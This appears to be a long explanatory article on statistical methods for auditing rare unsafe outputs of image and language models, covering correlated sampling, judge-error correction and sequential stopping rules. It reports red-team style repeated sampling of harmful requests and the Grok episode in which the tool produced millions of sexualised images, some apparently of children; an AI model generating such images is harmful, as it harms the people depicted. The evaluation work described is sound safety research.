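The model lets us estimate ρ from two published numbers, the share of unsafe images and the share of prompts with at least one. Xue and colleagues' rates for FLUX.1 Dev give a ρ of about 0.5, and Ziv and Sharif's rates for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large give about 0.36. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* also used ten images for each of its 1,184 prompts. If ρ were 0.5, its 11,840 images per model would estimate an overall rate about as precisely as 2,150 independent images.

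These values come from tests in which about a quarter of the images were unsafe. The beta distribution's limited range of shapes becomes a problem when failures are rare. It can have one hump or pile up near 0 and 1, but it can't describe a large group of harmless prompts alongside a small group that fails about 30% of the time. In the clean-test example above, the beta-binomial model requires about 690 prompts, while two other distributions with the same p and ρ require 925 and 410, and we can't tell from a test without failures which of the three is right.

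When data are scarce, the result also depends heavily on the starting assumptions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt's rate a beta prior and lets a program choose which prompt to sample next. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the program had sampled only 26% of the prompts after an average of one output per prompt, so the prior alone determined what the other 74% contributed to the result. By an average of four outputs per prompt, the program had sampled every prompt.

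### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Measuring how a model responds to a particular prompt requires repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with 10,000 answers to each request. They used the requests without the added tricks known as jailbreaks. The single deterministic answer was generated by always taking the most probable next token. The repeated answers used temperature 1.0, which draws each token according to the model's own probabilities. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

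| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of its answers is harmful, so the share of harmful answers may be far smaller than the share of requests. Some of the increase may also come from switching from a deterministic answer to random sampling, rather than from the larger number of answers.

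Taking more samples also reversed the order of two models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when few samples were taken, but to more requests after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen if one model has a small chance of failing on many requests while the other fails often on fewer requests. Which model is safer then depends on whether users ask once or repeat the same request.

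The same design would be inefficient for estimating an overall failure rate. Each model produced 3.13 million answers, but if ρ were 0.3, no number of answers to the 313 requests could estimate that rate more precisely than about 1,040 independent answers would. Angell and colleagues needed so many answers because they wanted to estimate the elicitation probability of each request. When all 10,000 answers to a request were harmless, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on that probability.

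### Accelerated prompt stress testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is a smaller study that makes a broader claim for repetition. It borrows the idea from engineers who expose electronics to heat and vibration to reveal hidden faults. The study gave GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. A shallow test used three answers per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

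In the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is perfect. In the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed in 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that repeated testing reveals differences in reliability that shallow testing misses.

Repetition can't explain most of that difference. Sampling 100 answers per prompt instead of three makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the expected failure rate. Scoring explains part of the difference, because the shallow score gives half credit to an answer that fails to refuse outright, while the deep test counts it as a failure. Applying the shallow scoring to the deep test's results gives about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, which still doesn't close the gap. Gemma's remaining gap of 0.10 is about six times the standard error of a 270-answer test, so something other than depth must have differed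 between the two runs.

The failure rates also depended on the definition of failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful answers, the rates fell to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's other failures were gibberish.

Broadwater also found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt and suggested stopping there, but they settle on the rate for those 90 prompts only. At temperature 0, a model should give nearly the same answer every time, which pushes ρ towards 1. If ρ reached 1, the 9,000 answers per model would be only as informative as 90 independent answers. The margin around Gemma's 19.5% would then be about 8 percentage points if the prompts were treated as a sample from a wider population. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, and resampled whole prompts to calculate the margins when comparing temperatures. This method accounts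 for correlation between answers to the same prompt, provided the test has found some failures.

### Seeds in image and video generators

No published study appears to have sampled an image generator thousands of times per prompt to measure rare unsafe output. The closest is a supplementary experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, which ran 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. About 57% of the prompts produced no unsafe images, 40% produced them on some but not all seeds, and 2% produced them on every seed. If every prompt had shared the overall unsafe rate of 15.6%, only about 7% would have produced none.

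A beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 reproduces this pattern well, predicting that 58% of prompts produce no unsafe images and 1.6% produce only unsafe images. The design effect is then 8.5. Friedrich and colleagues report a margin of ±1.1 percentage points, which matches the binomial formula for 4,096 independent images. A margin of ±3.2 points would be more accurate for generalizing to other prompts of the same kind. Sixteen images are also too few to show that a prompt is safe, since a prompt that produces no unsafe images could still have an elicitation probability of up to 17%.

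A harmless failure in video generation has a similar ρ. In *EmoTrace-Bench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran 448 prompts through the generator Kling-3.0 three times with different seeds, and a judge model decided whether each video conveyed the requested emotion. The success rate stayed between 72.5% and 76.1%, but 16% to 20% of the prompts changed result from one run to another. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 to 0.58. When runs have similar success rates, kappa is a rough estimate of ρ. Judge errors probably lowered kappa, and Kling's automatic rewriting of prompts, which differed between runs, may have lowered it too.

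All three runs used the same 448 prompts, so the stable average doesn't show that a different set of 448 would give the same result. The prompts were also related to each other, because Wang and colleagues built them from only 16 scenes. They therefore repeated their analysis, resampling the prompts from each scene as a group, and reached the same conclusion about the seeds.

Reusing the same few seeds for every prompt introduces another correlation. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that some seeds consistently produce greyscale images or visible borders, and that a classifier can tell from an image which seed produced it with over 99.9% accuracy. Li and colleagues found that differences between seeds carried over to kinds of object they had not used before, with 38.3% of images correct for the best seed and 17.5% for the worst. If N prompts all share the same m seeds, the design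 effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ_prompt + (N − 1)ρ_seed.

The last term grows with the number of prompts, so even a small seed correlation matters. With 1,000 prompts, the same ten seeds used for every prompt, and ρ_prompt = 0.3, a ρ_seed of 0.01 raises the design effect from 3.7 to 13.7. The 10,000 images then give about as much precision as 730 independent ones. Li and colleagues' main counting experiment implies a ρ_seed of roughly 0.01, though it could be much smaller for unsafe images. Drawing a new seed for every image removes the term without requiring more images.

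## How do labelling errors change the measured rate?

All the sample sizes so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly. With an imperfect judge, the share of outputs that it flags, known as the apparent rate, is

q = p · Se + (1 − p) · FPR,

where Se is the judge's sensitivity and FPR its false positive rate. The first term is the share of outputs that are true failures and get flagged, and the second is the share that are acceptable but get flagged by mistake.

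Suppose a model makes a million images and 100 of them are failures. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the failures and about 1,000 of the acceptable images. The raw count of about 1,090 is roughly eleven times the true number, and only about one in 12 flagged images is a real failure, even though the judge labels 99.9% of the images correctly.

False flags keep the apparent rate above a minimum, however safe the model is. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 images with no flags. If this judge checked that many images from a flawless model, it would flag at least one 95% of the time. Missed failures make a test with no flags look like stronger evidence than it is. Such a test of n outputs bounds p · Se at 3/n, so the auditor must divide 3/n by the sensitivity, Se, to get a bound on p. A limit of 1 in 1,000 then requires about 3,330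 outputs at 90% sensitivity and about 15,000 at 20%.

### Correcting the count

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges, and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a group of outputs that people have also labelled. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, the true rate.

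The correction gives the right answer only because the auditor knows the false positive rate exactly. If the auditor took that rate to be 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected count would be 211 failures in the million. At 0.11% it would be minus 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance. When failures are rare, the correction is unstable even with an excellent judge, because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

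Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less than errors in the false positive rate. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% only raises the corrected count from 100 to 113. Most of the calibration set should therefore be acceptable images, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an adaptive method for choosing the set that shortens the confidence interval. But people would have to label about 1.9 million acceptable images, more than the test itself contains, before uncertainty in the false positive rate changed the corrected count by no more than 50 either way. Even if both error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a margin of about 72 either way, which is the precision of a test with only 74,000 perfectly labelled images.

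In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier that looked for similar pairs of peer-review comments wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false positive rate of 3.2%. Correcting for these errors turns any apparent rate below 3.2% into a negative estimate, which the study sets to zero. A zero therefore means that similar pairs are too rare for the classifier to measure, not that there are none. To calculate confidence intervals, the study resamples both the papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times. An image audit could resample prompts instead of papers, but if the calibration set happened to contain no false positives, every resample would also have a false positive rate of zero, and the interval would be too narrow.

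*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with language model agents in which the automatic judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or below, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The study also warns against mixing units, because it had measured sensitivity per type of defect but the apparent rate per conversation turn. An image auditor would make the same mistake by using the share of bad prompts the judge catches to correct a rate per image.

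### Reviewing the flags and sampling the rest

Two-stage labelling avoids most of the false positive problem. The judge checks all million images, and people then review every image it flags. In the example, they review 1,090 images and confirm 90 failures. Human review costs far more per image than an automatic judge, but only about one image in 900 needs it. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the 1,000 false flags, they add 20 false failures to the count, so it is worth having a second person check the confirmed images.

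Reviewing the flagged images can't recover failures that the judge missed, so people also label a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they check 3,000 and find no failures, the rule of three implies that up to 1 in 1,000 unflagged images could still be failures. With 998,910 unflagged images, that would be about 1,000 missed failures besides the 90 confirmed ones. The true number missed is ten, and a sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including any of them.

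A clean sample of this size therefore shows only that the judge's sensitivity is above roughly 8%. It could expose a judge that misses nearly everything, but it can't distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 50%. To lower the limit to ten missed failures, people would have to check about 260,000 unflagged images without finding one. (The rule of three gives 300,000, but it ignores the fact that so large a sample leaves fewer images unchecked.)

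### Known failures or a random sample?

A cheaper way to measure sensitivity is to run the judge on images already known to be failures. If it flags 180 of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 94%. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by 90% gives an estimated total of 100, and dividing by the ends of the interval gives a range of 96 to 106, which reflects uncertainty about sensitivity alone. These 200 labels narrow the estimate far more than the 3,000 labels on random unflagged images did.

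This relies on the known failures being as easy to detect as the ones in the test. If the auditor collected them from images that the same judge had flagged earlier, the judge's measured sensitivity would be 100%, because the set would exclude every failure it had missed. Images from adversarial prompts may also be easier to detect than a half-hidden nude figure in the background of a beach scene. The set should contain failures that users or human reviewers found without the judge's help, and cover every category in the rule.

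*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that error rates measured this way can in principle serve for several models, provided that the judge behaves the same on all of them. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption. People label a random sample of outputs from the model under test, and the judge labels both the sample and all the other outputs. The version called PPI++ then calculates

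estimate = H + λ · (q_all − q_sample),

where H is the share of failures that people found in the sample, and q_all and q_sample are the shares that the judge flagged among all outputs and in the sample. If the sample happens to contain more flagged outputs than usual, the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the judge, and the method chooses it to minimize the variance.

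This method has little data to use when failures are rare. A random sample of 3,000 from the million images contains no failures 74% of the time. H is then zero, the human labels show no relationship with the judge's flags, and the best λ computed from the data is also zero, so the estimate is zero. If λ is fixed at 1, each flagged image in the sample lowers the estimate by 333 failures per million. Three flagged images give an estimate of 90 per million, and four give minus 243.

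The judge cuts the variance by the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. For small p, this is approximately the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.083, or about 7%, which makes 3,000 human labels with the judge as informative as about 3,240 without it. If 30% of images were failures, the same judge would cut the variance by 86%, making each human label as informative as about seven without it. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits common failures. For rare ones, an auditor does better by reviewing all the flags, measuring sensitivity on a varied set of known failures, and sampling unflagged images to catch large errors in the sensitivity estimate.

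### A hundred human labels for ten thousand images

Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, tested a Bayesian version of the correction on text and images. They measured successes rather than failures, but the arithmetic is the same. Three language models each wrote 10,000 short stories with a requested mood, and three image generators each made 10,000 pictures of one to six animals of a requested kind. Two researchers independently labelled 100 outputs from each model and resolved disagreements by discussion. Automatic classifiers labelled every output.

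For stories by Llama-3.3-70B, human labels gave a success rate of 87%, while three classifiers gave rates from 61% to 80%. With 10,000 labels each, the classifiers had sampling margins of about one percentage point or less, but these margins did not account for their much larger bias.

The image generator Stable Cascade is the closest example of the rare-event problem, because it seldom drew the right number of animals. People found 5 correct images in 100. In 10,000 images, the vision-language model LLaVA found no correct ones, while the object detectors YOLOv8 and DETR found 1,006 and 918. LLaVA missed all five correct images in the human-labelled set, so its measured sensitivity is zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. For the two detectors, the formula gives about 11%, which is further from the human figure of 5% than their raw rates of about 10% and 9%.

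The Bayesian method treats the success rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate as three unknowns. It uses the human labels to give each a beta distribution, then keeps the combinations that are consistent with the classifier's total. For Stable Cascade, the published results imply estimates of roughly 4% with LLaVA, 8% with YOLOv8 and 9% with DETR. These are much closer together than the raw counts, and all are compatible with 5 successes in 100.

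Most of the information in the estimates came from human labels. Saaro and colleagues calculated that the roughly 10,000 automatic labels for a model added at most as much information as 104 human labels for text and 270 for images. LLaVA's labels for Stable Cascade had a value of about minus 33 on this measure, so including them made the estimate less certain.

The study is also evidence against reusing a judge's error rates from one generator on another. LLaVA's sensitivity was 89% on images from FLUX.1-dev, 79% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0% on Stable Cascade, though the last figure rests on only five correct images. Saaro and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs separate calibration for each generator. An auditor who measures sensitivity on known failures should therefore include some from the model under test.

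### Flags on harmless prompts

Prompts that don't ask for anything forbidden may seem a simple way to measure a false positive rate, since any flag looks like a mistake. Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, ran 10,000 prompts through five open image generators and had a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, label the images. On prompts that did not request the category in question, the judge flagged these shares, depending on the generator:

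| Category | Prompts that did not request it | Images flagged for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 7,600 | 0.12% to 0.53% |
| Gore | 7,896 | 0.42% to 3.20% |
| Five protected cartoon characters | 7,501 | 0.03% to 0.07% |

The team states that these are not measured false positive rates, because a harmless prompt can produce a real failure. Some of the gore flags are probably correct, because the prompts counted as non-gore include fights described without any injury, and any visible blood in an image counts as gore.

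The rates are still useful as ceilings. Neither term in the equation for q can be negative, so the judge's false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of images it flagged. The lowest rate, 0.03%, was two flagged images in 7,501. Allowing for chance, the false positive rate for that category, generator and set of prompts is below about 0.08%. The flagged share, divided by the judge's sensitivity to account for missed failures, is also a ceiling on the true failure rate. The judge was told to accept blurred or ambiguous images, which keeps false flags low but can also hide failures.

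In a manual audit of about 1,000 images, more than 98% of the labels were correct. The error rate could therefore be nearly 2%, which is higher than all but two of the 15 rates for harmless prompts. Reviewing the flagged images would be more informative. The highest rate, 3.20%, corresponds to about 253 images, few enough for one person to sort into real gore and false alarms. The corrected rate would still apply to only one seed, because the team generated every image with seed 42.

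### Grok's images in January 2026

If researchers can obtain a fair sample of a deployed service's outputs, they can study its responses to the prompts people actually use. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit posted pictures with one click through Grok, xAI's AI tool. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Researchers classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

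Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so the estimated totals are 3.0 million sexualised images and 23,338 images of children. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 101 images of children in a sample of 20,000 is about 82 to 123, which gives a total between 19,000 and 28,000. The sampling margin on the 65% share of sexualised images is only 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. If the sample had contained no images of children, the upper limit from the rule of three would still have been about 690 among the 4.6 million.

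The estimate doesn't need a design effect, even though users often made several images from one photograph, because the researchers drew individual images at random from a fixed collection and the totals describe only that collection. To predict the share for another week, an analyst would have to allow for images that come from the same user or original photograph, and for changes to the service, such as the restriction to paying users on 9 January.

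Judge error could be much larger than the sampling margin. Center for Countering Digital Hate researchers used an AI tool, which the technology news site Red Hot Cyber identifies as GPT-4.1-mini, and report an F1 score of 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so different combinations of the two can give the same score. If the tool made no false flags, the true share of sexualised images would be about 72%, or 3.3 million images. If it missed no sexualised images, the true share would be about 59%, or 2.7 million. This range is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval, and it assumes that the tool performed as well on the sample as in the test that produced the score.

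For the images of children, people checked the AI-assisted results to confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18. This check, the first half of two-stage labelling, removes false flags but does not recover images that the software missed. If the software found 80% of the images of children, the estimate would rise from about 23,000 to 29,000, just above the upper end of the sampling interval.

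Two other investigations examined Grok's images over overlapping periods. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images.

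| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, random sample | 525,000 | 20,000, from 8,500 users |
| Dates of those images | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 1 to 7 Jan | 25 Dec to 1 Jan |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Judge | AI tool, F1 of 95% | Two AI models, selection checked by hand | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 100 images checked by hand |
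| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

With samples this large, chance explains almost none of the differences between the three shares. Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. In the AI Forensics data, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so counting only women would lower the 53% to about 43%, close to the Times figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the two sets of images overlap by only one day and different judges labelled them. Conger and colleagues also describe their estimate as conservative.

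According to the Times, Grok produced about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Most of the days that AI Forensics studied fell before this surge, when users may have been asking for different things. The groups could label one shared set of images with each judge under each definition to measure how much of the difference between their original shares comes from the judge and the definition. The rest would come from the period and the way each group collected its images.

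The figures for children differ more. Gemini judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection, compared with 0.5% in the other study. If both collections are treated as random samples, the interval is about 20 to 43 for Bouchaud's 30 images and 82 to 123 for the other study's 101, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The 101 images could include sexual poses as well as revealing clothes, and most came from after the surge. Bouchaud's separate check of 100 random-looking images is too small to settle the matter, since at a rate of 0.15% it would usually contain no such image.

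These percentages don't measure the probability that Grok would comply with a harmful request, because the samples contain only images that Grok made and leave out requests it refused. The Center also didn't analyse the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many people had consented to the edits or whether the original photographs were already sexualised. The Times analysis covered posts on X but not Grok's separate app and website, which continued to let users make sexual content in private.

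Outside researchers also depend on access to the platform. The Times obtained its count of Grok's images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Oliver Marsh of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch reports that X blocked the organisation's research into such images. A company that runs a service could sample its own logs, which would also contain prompts, refusals and images that users never posted.

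## When may testing stop early?

With an ordinary confidence bound, stopping as soon as the results look conclusive raises the chance of passing a bad model. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the model fails at exactly that rate. The auditor keeps testing and stops the first time the 95% upper bound on the rate drops to the limit. The bound reaches the limit after 2,995 outputs with no failures, 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. Any one of these tests, chosen in advance, would pass the model about 5% of the time. An auditor who accepts whichever succeeds first passes it more than twice as often.

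| Outputs | Failures so far | Chance of passing at this point | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4,740 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 6,290 | 2 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 1.4% | 10.8% |

The 2.6% is the chance of exactly one failure in the first 2,995 outputs (15%) multiplied by the chance of none in the next 1,745 (17%). The total keeps rising as the auditor tolerates more failures, and it eventually reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of outputs.

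Statisticians call this problem optional stopping and know it best from medicine. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of a useless treatment, with a 30% response rate in both groups. In each trial they tested for a benefit 20 times, after every ten patients per group, at a nominal error rate of 2.5%. They found a false benefit in 14.8% of trials. A Bayesian rule that stopped once the treatment had a 97.5% probability of being better still had an error rate of 13.5%.

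### Stopping when the verdict can't change

A fixed test can stop once the failures exceed the number allowed. The remaining outputs couldn't change the verdict, so stopping early doesn't affect the error rates. If the auditor allows three failures in 7,750 outputs, the test ends after an average of about 3,930 outputs for a model that fails once in 1,000, and about 400 for one that fails once in 100. Stopping early saves almost no outputs when the model is good, because the auditor has to test nearly all 7,750 to rule out a fourth failure.

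### A few planned looks

Group-sequential tests allow early acceptance as well. The auditor plans a few looks at the data and makes each one stricter than a single test, so that the combined error rate stays at 5%. The auditor could look after 3,500 outputs and pass the model if none has failed. If exactly one has failed, testing continues to 5,175 outputs, and the model passes if there are no more failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs has a 3% chance of passing at the first look and a 2% chance of passing at the second.

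A model that fails once in 10,000 outputs passes this test 91% of the time, and the test uses about 3,820 outputs on average. The fixed test that allows one failure in 4,740 outputs passes the same model 92% of the time and uses about 4,600 outputs on average, even if it stops at the second failure. The extra look reduces the average number of outputs by about 17%.

Two designs from medicine divide the permitted error differently among the looks. Pocock's uses the same critical value at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. Both usually rely on the bell-curve approximation, which can be inaccurate for rare failures, so an audit should calculate the exact binomial probabilities instead, as in the two-look example.

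### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, checks the evidence after every output. It compares how well two failure rates explain the results. Take a bad rate of 1 in 1,000 and a good rate of 1 in 10,000, with both error rates set to 5%. After x failures and c clean outputs, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

x · ln(0.001/0.0001) − c · ln(0.9999/0.999) = 2.303x − 0.0009005c.

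The auditor rejects the model when this reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 and accepts it when it reaches −2.944.

Dividing the test's steps and thresholds by 0.0009005 turns it into a counter that starts at zero, rises by one with every clean output and falls by about 2,557 with every failure. The model passes at +3,270, so it passes if the first 3,270 outputs are all clean. With one failure, passing takes about 5,830 clean outputs in total, and with two, about 8,380. The auditor rejects the model at −3,270, which takes two failures within roughly the first 1,840 outputs or three within roughly the first 4,400.

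Of the fixed tests considered earlier, the smallest that keeps both error rates at or below 5% allows two failures in 6,290 outputs. The table compares it with Wald's test, assuming the fixed test stops at the third failure.

| True failure rate | Passes Wald's test | Average outputs, Wald | Average outputs, fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3,270 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 4,160 | 6,250 |
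| 5 in 10,000 | 38% | 4,850 | 4,780 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2,480 | 2,930 |
| 1 in 100 | almost never | 200 | 300 |

Both tests reject very bad models within a few hundred outputs. Wald's test saves a third of the outputs for a good model, but none for a model whose failure rate is half the limit, because the evidence doesn't favour either rate for long. Showing that a failure rate is low still takes thousands of outputs without a failure. Wald's test needs 3,270 even for a model that never fails, slightly more than the 2,995 of a zero-failure test, but it allows a model to pass after a failure.

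The boundaries are slightly approximate because each failure moves the counter so far that it usually overshoots the rejection line. The actual error rates are 5.1% for passing the bad model and 2.3% for rejecting the good one. Models with failure rates above 1 in 1,000 pass less than 5.1% of the time.

The test has no maximum length, so the auditor needs a budget and a rule for what to do when it runs out. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used Wald-type boundaries to check whether a classifier's approval rates for two groups differed by more than a set tolerance. When the difference was close to the tolerance, the audit often ended without a verdict. An auditor can count such a result as a failure to pass without weakening the safety claim.

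A person also has to confirm each flagged output before it counts as a failure. Otherwise, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would make Wald's test reject a flawless model about 95% of the time.

### A bet against the bad model

E-values offer another way to check after every output. Suppose a gambler doubts that the model is bad, meaning that it fails at least once in 1,000 outputs. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next output will be clean. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.0009 after a clean output and by 0.1 after a failure. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is

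0.999 × 1.0009 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. The money at any moment is the e-value, and large winnings are evidence that the model isn't bad.

The auditor passes the model when the money reaches $20. If the model is bad, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would profit on average from a game that is at best fair. This limit is called Ville's inequality (1939), and it holds however often the auditor checks the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of bet against the hypothesis that a model's risk exceeds a limit, because ordinary p-values are not valid when the decision to stop depends on the results.

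With this bet, reaching $20 takes 3,327 outputs if none fail, and each failure adds about 2,557 clean outputs to the total needed. These numbers are almost the same as for Wald's test because the bet's multipliers are the likelihood ratios for the same two failure rates. The bet differs in having a threshold of 20 instead of 19 and no rejection line.

The next table shows what the auditor gives up to be able to stop at any moment. Each fixed test is valid only if the auditor chose its row in advance, while the betting test is valid for all the rows at once.

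| Failures | Outputs, fixed test | Outputs, bet | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 | 11% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 5,884 | 24% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 8,441 | 34% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 10,998 | 42% |

The number of clean outputs needed to reach $20 depends on the stake. A gambler who bets everything on every output being clean needs 2,995 but loses all the money at the first failure, so this bet is identical to the zero-failure test. A cautious bet aimed at models that fail 5 times in 10,000 loses only half the money on a failure but needs 5,987 clean outputs. Against such a model, the money from the bolder bet in the table usually shrinks in the long run, even though the model is within the limit. The average across runs still grows, but only because of rare runs with unusually few failures. An auditor who doesn't know what failure rate to expect can split the starting dollar among several bets and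 add up the winnings. The guarantee still holds as long as the auditor sets each stake before seeing the output.

Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated trials of a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, and measured how often each method detected the benefit. With 20 looks, the group-sequential test detected it in 86.1% of trials and the e-value in 72.3%. With five looks, the figures were 87.0% and 68.6%. With a look after every pair of patients, they were 10.0% and 75.0%, but this last comparison is doubtful because the group-sequential test also had an error rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%. The stake mattered at least as much as the method. Betting 10% of the money each time instead of 31% reduced the e-value's detection rate from 72% to 12%.

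They also applied e-values to the few deaths in a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery. Seven of 100 patients died after treatment A and one of 100 after each of treatments B and C. The order of the deaths was not available, so they simulated one. The e-value peaked at 15.3 for A against B and 45.8 for A against C, so only the second comparison passed the threshold of 40, even though both had the same number of deaths. Seven winning bets in a row produce an e-value of 45.8, so all of A's deaths must have come before C's. With so few events, whether a test stops early can depend on their order.

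An auditor can use these bets to compute an upper bound that remains valid throughout the test. The auditor places a separate bet against every possible failure rate and discards a rate once the bet against it reaches $20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, which has at least a 95% probability of containing the true rate at every point in the test. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses this method to audit labels, with two bets per value so that values can be discarded for being too high or too low. If each bet is designed for a true rate one-tenth of the rate it tests, the upper bound after n clean outputs is 3.33/n, compared with 3/n for a test whose size is fixed in advance.

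An auditor who generates several images from each prompt should bet once per prompt rather than once per image. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) gives the general rule of combining related results into independent blocks and betting once per block. In some audits, the auditor can also choose each test case after seeing the previous results, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops e-values for this. Choosing prompts this way doesn't help to bound a failure rate over a prompt distribution, because the auditor still has to draw every prompt at random from that distribution.

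### Savings in recent studies

Recent studies of AI systems have saved a lot of computation by using sequential tests, but the differences they measured were much larger than a rare failure rate. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's design to stored results for 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 600 of the full benchmark's roughly 14,400 questions and added 100 at a time. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the questions.

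In a comparison of 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the questions when scores differed by more than two points. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. The test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, but part of that gain came from using more questions for difficult pairs. Discarding weak models early saved more. Dropping models that scored below 60 points and measuring the rest to within two points took 30% of the questions in total.

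A margin of 2.5 percentage points is 25 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the 80% saving does not apply to rare failures. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and also concluded that the savings depend on difficulty and that close comparisons may need almost the full benchmark. They add that testing in stages can take longer from start to finish, because each batch has to wait for the results of the previous one.

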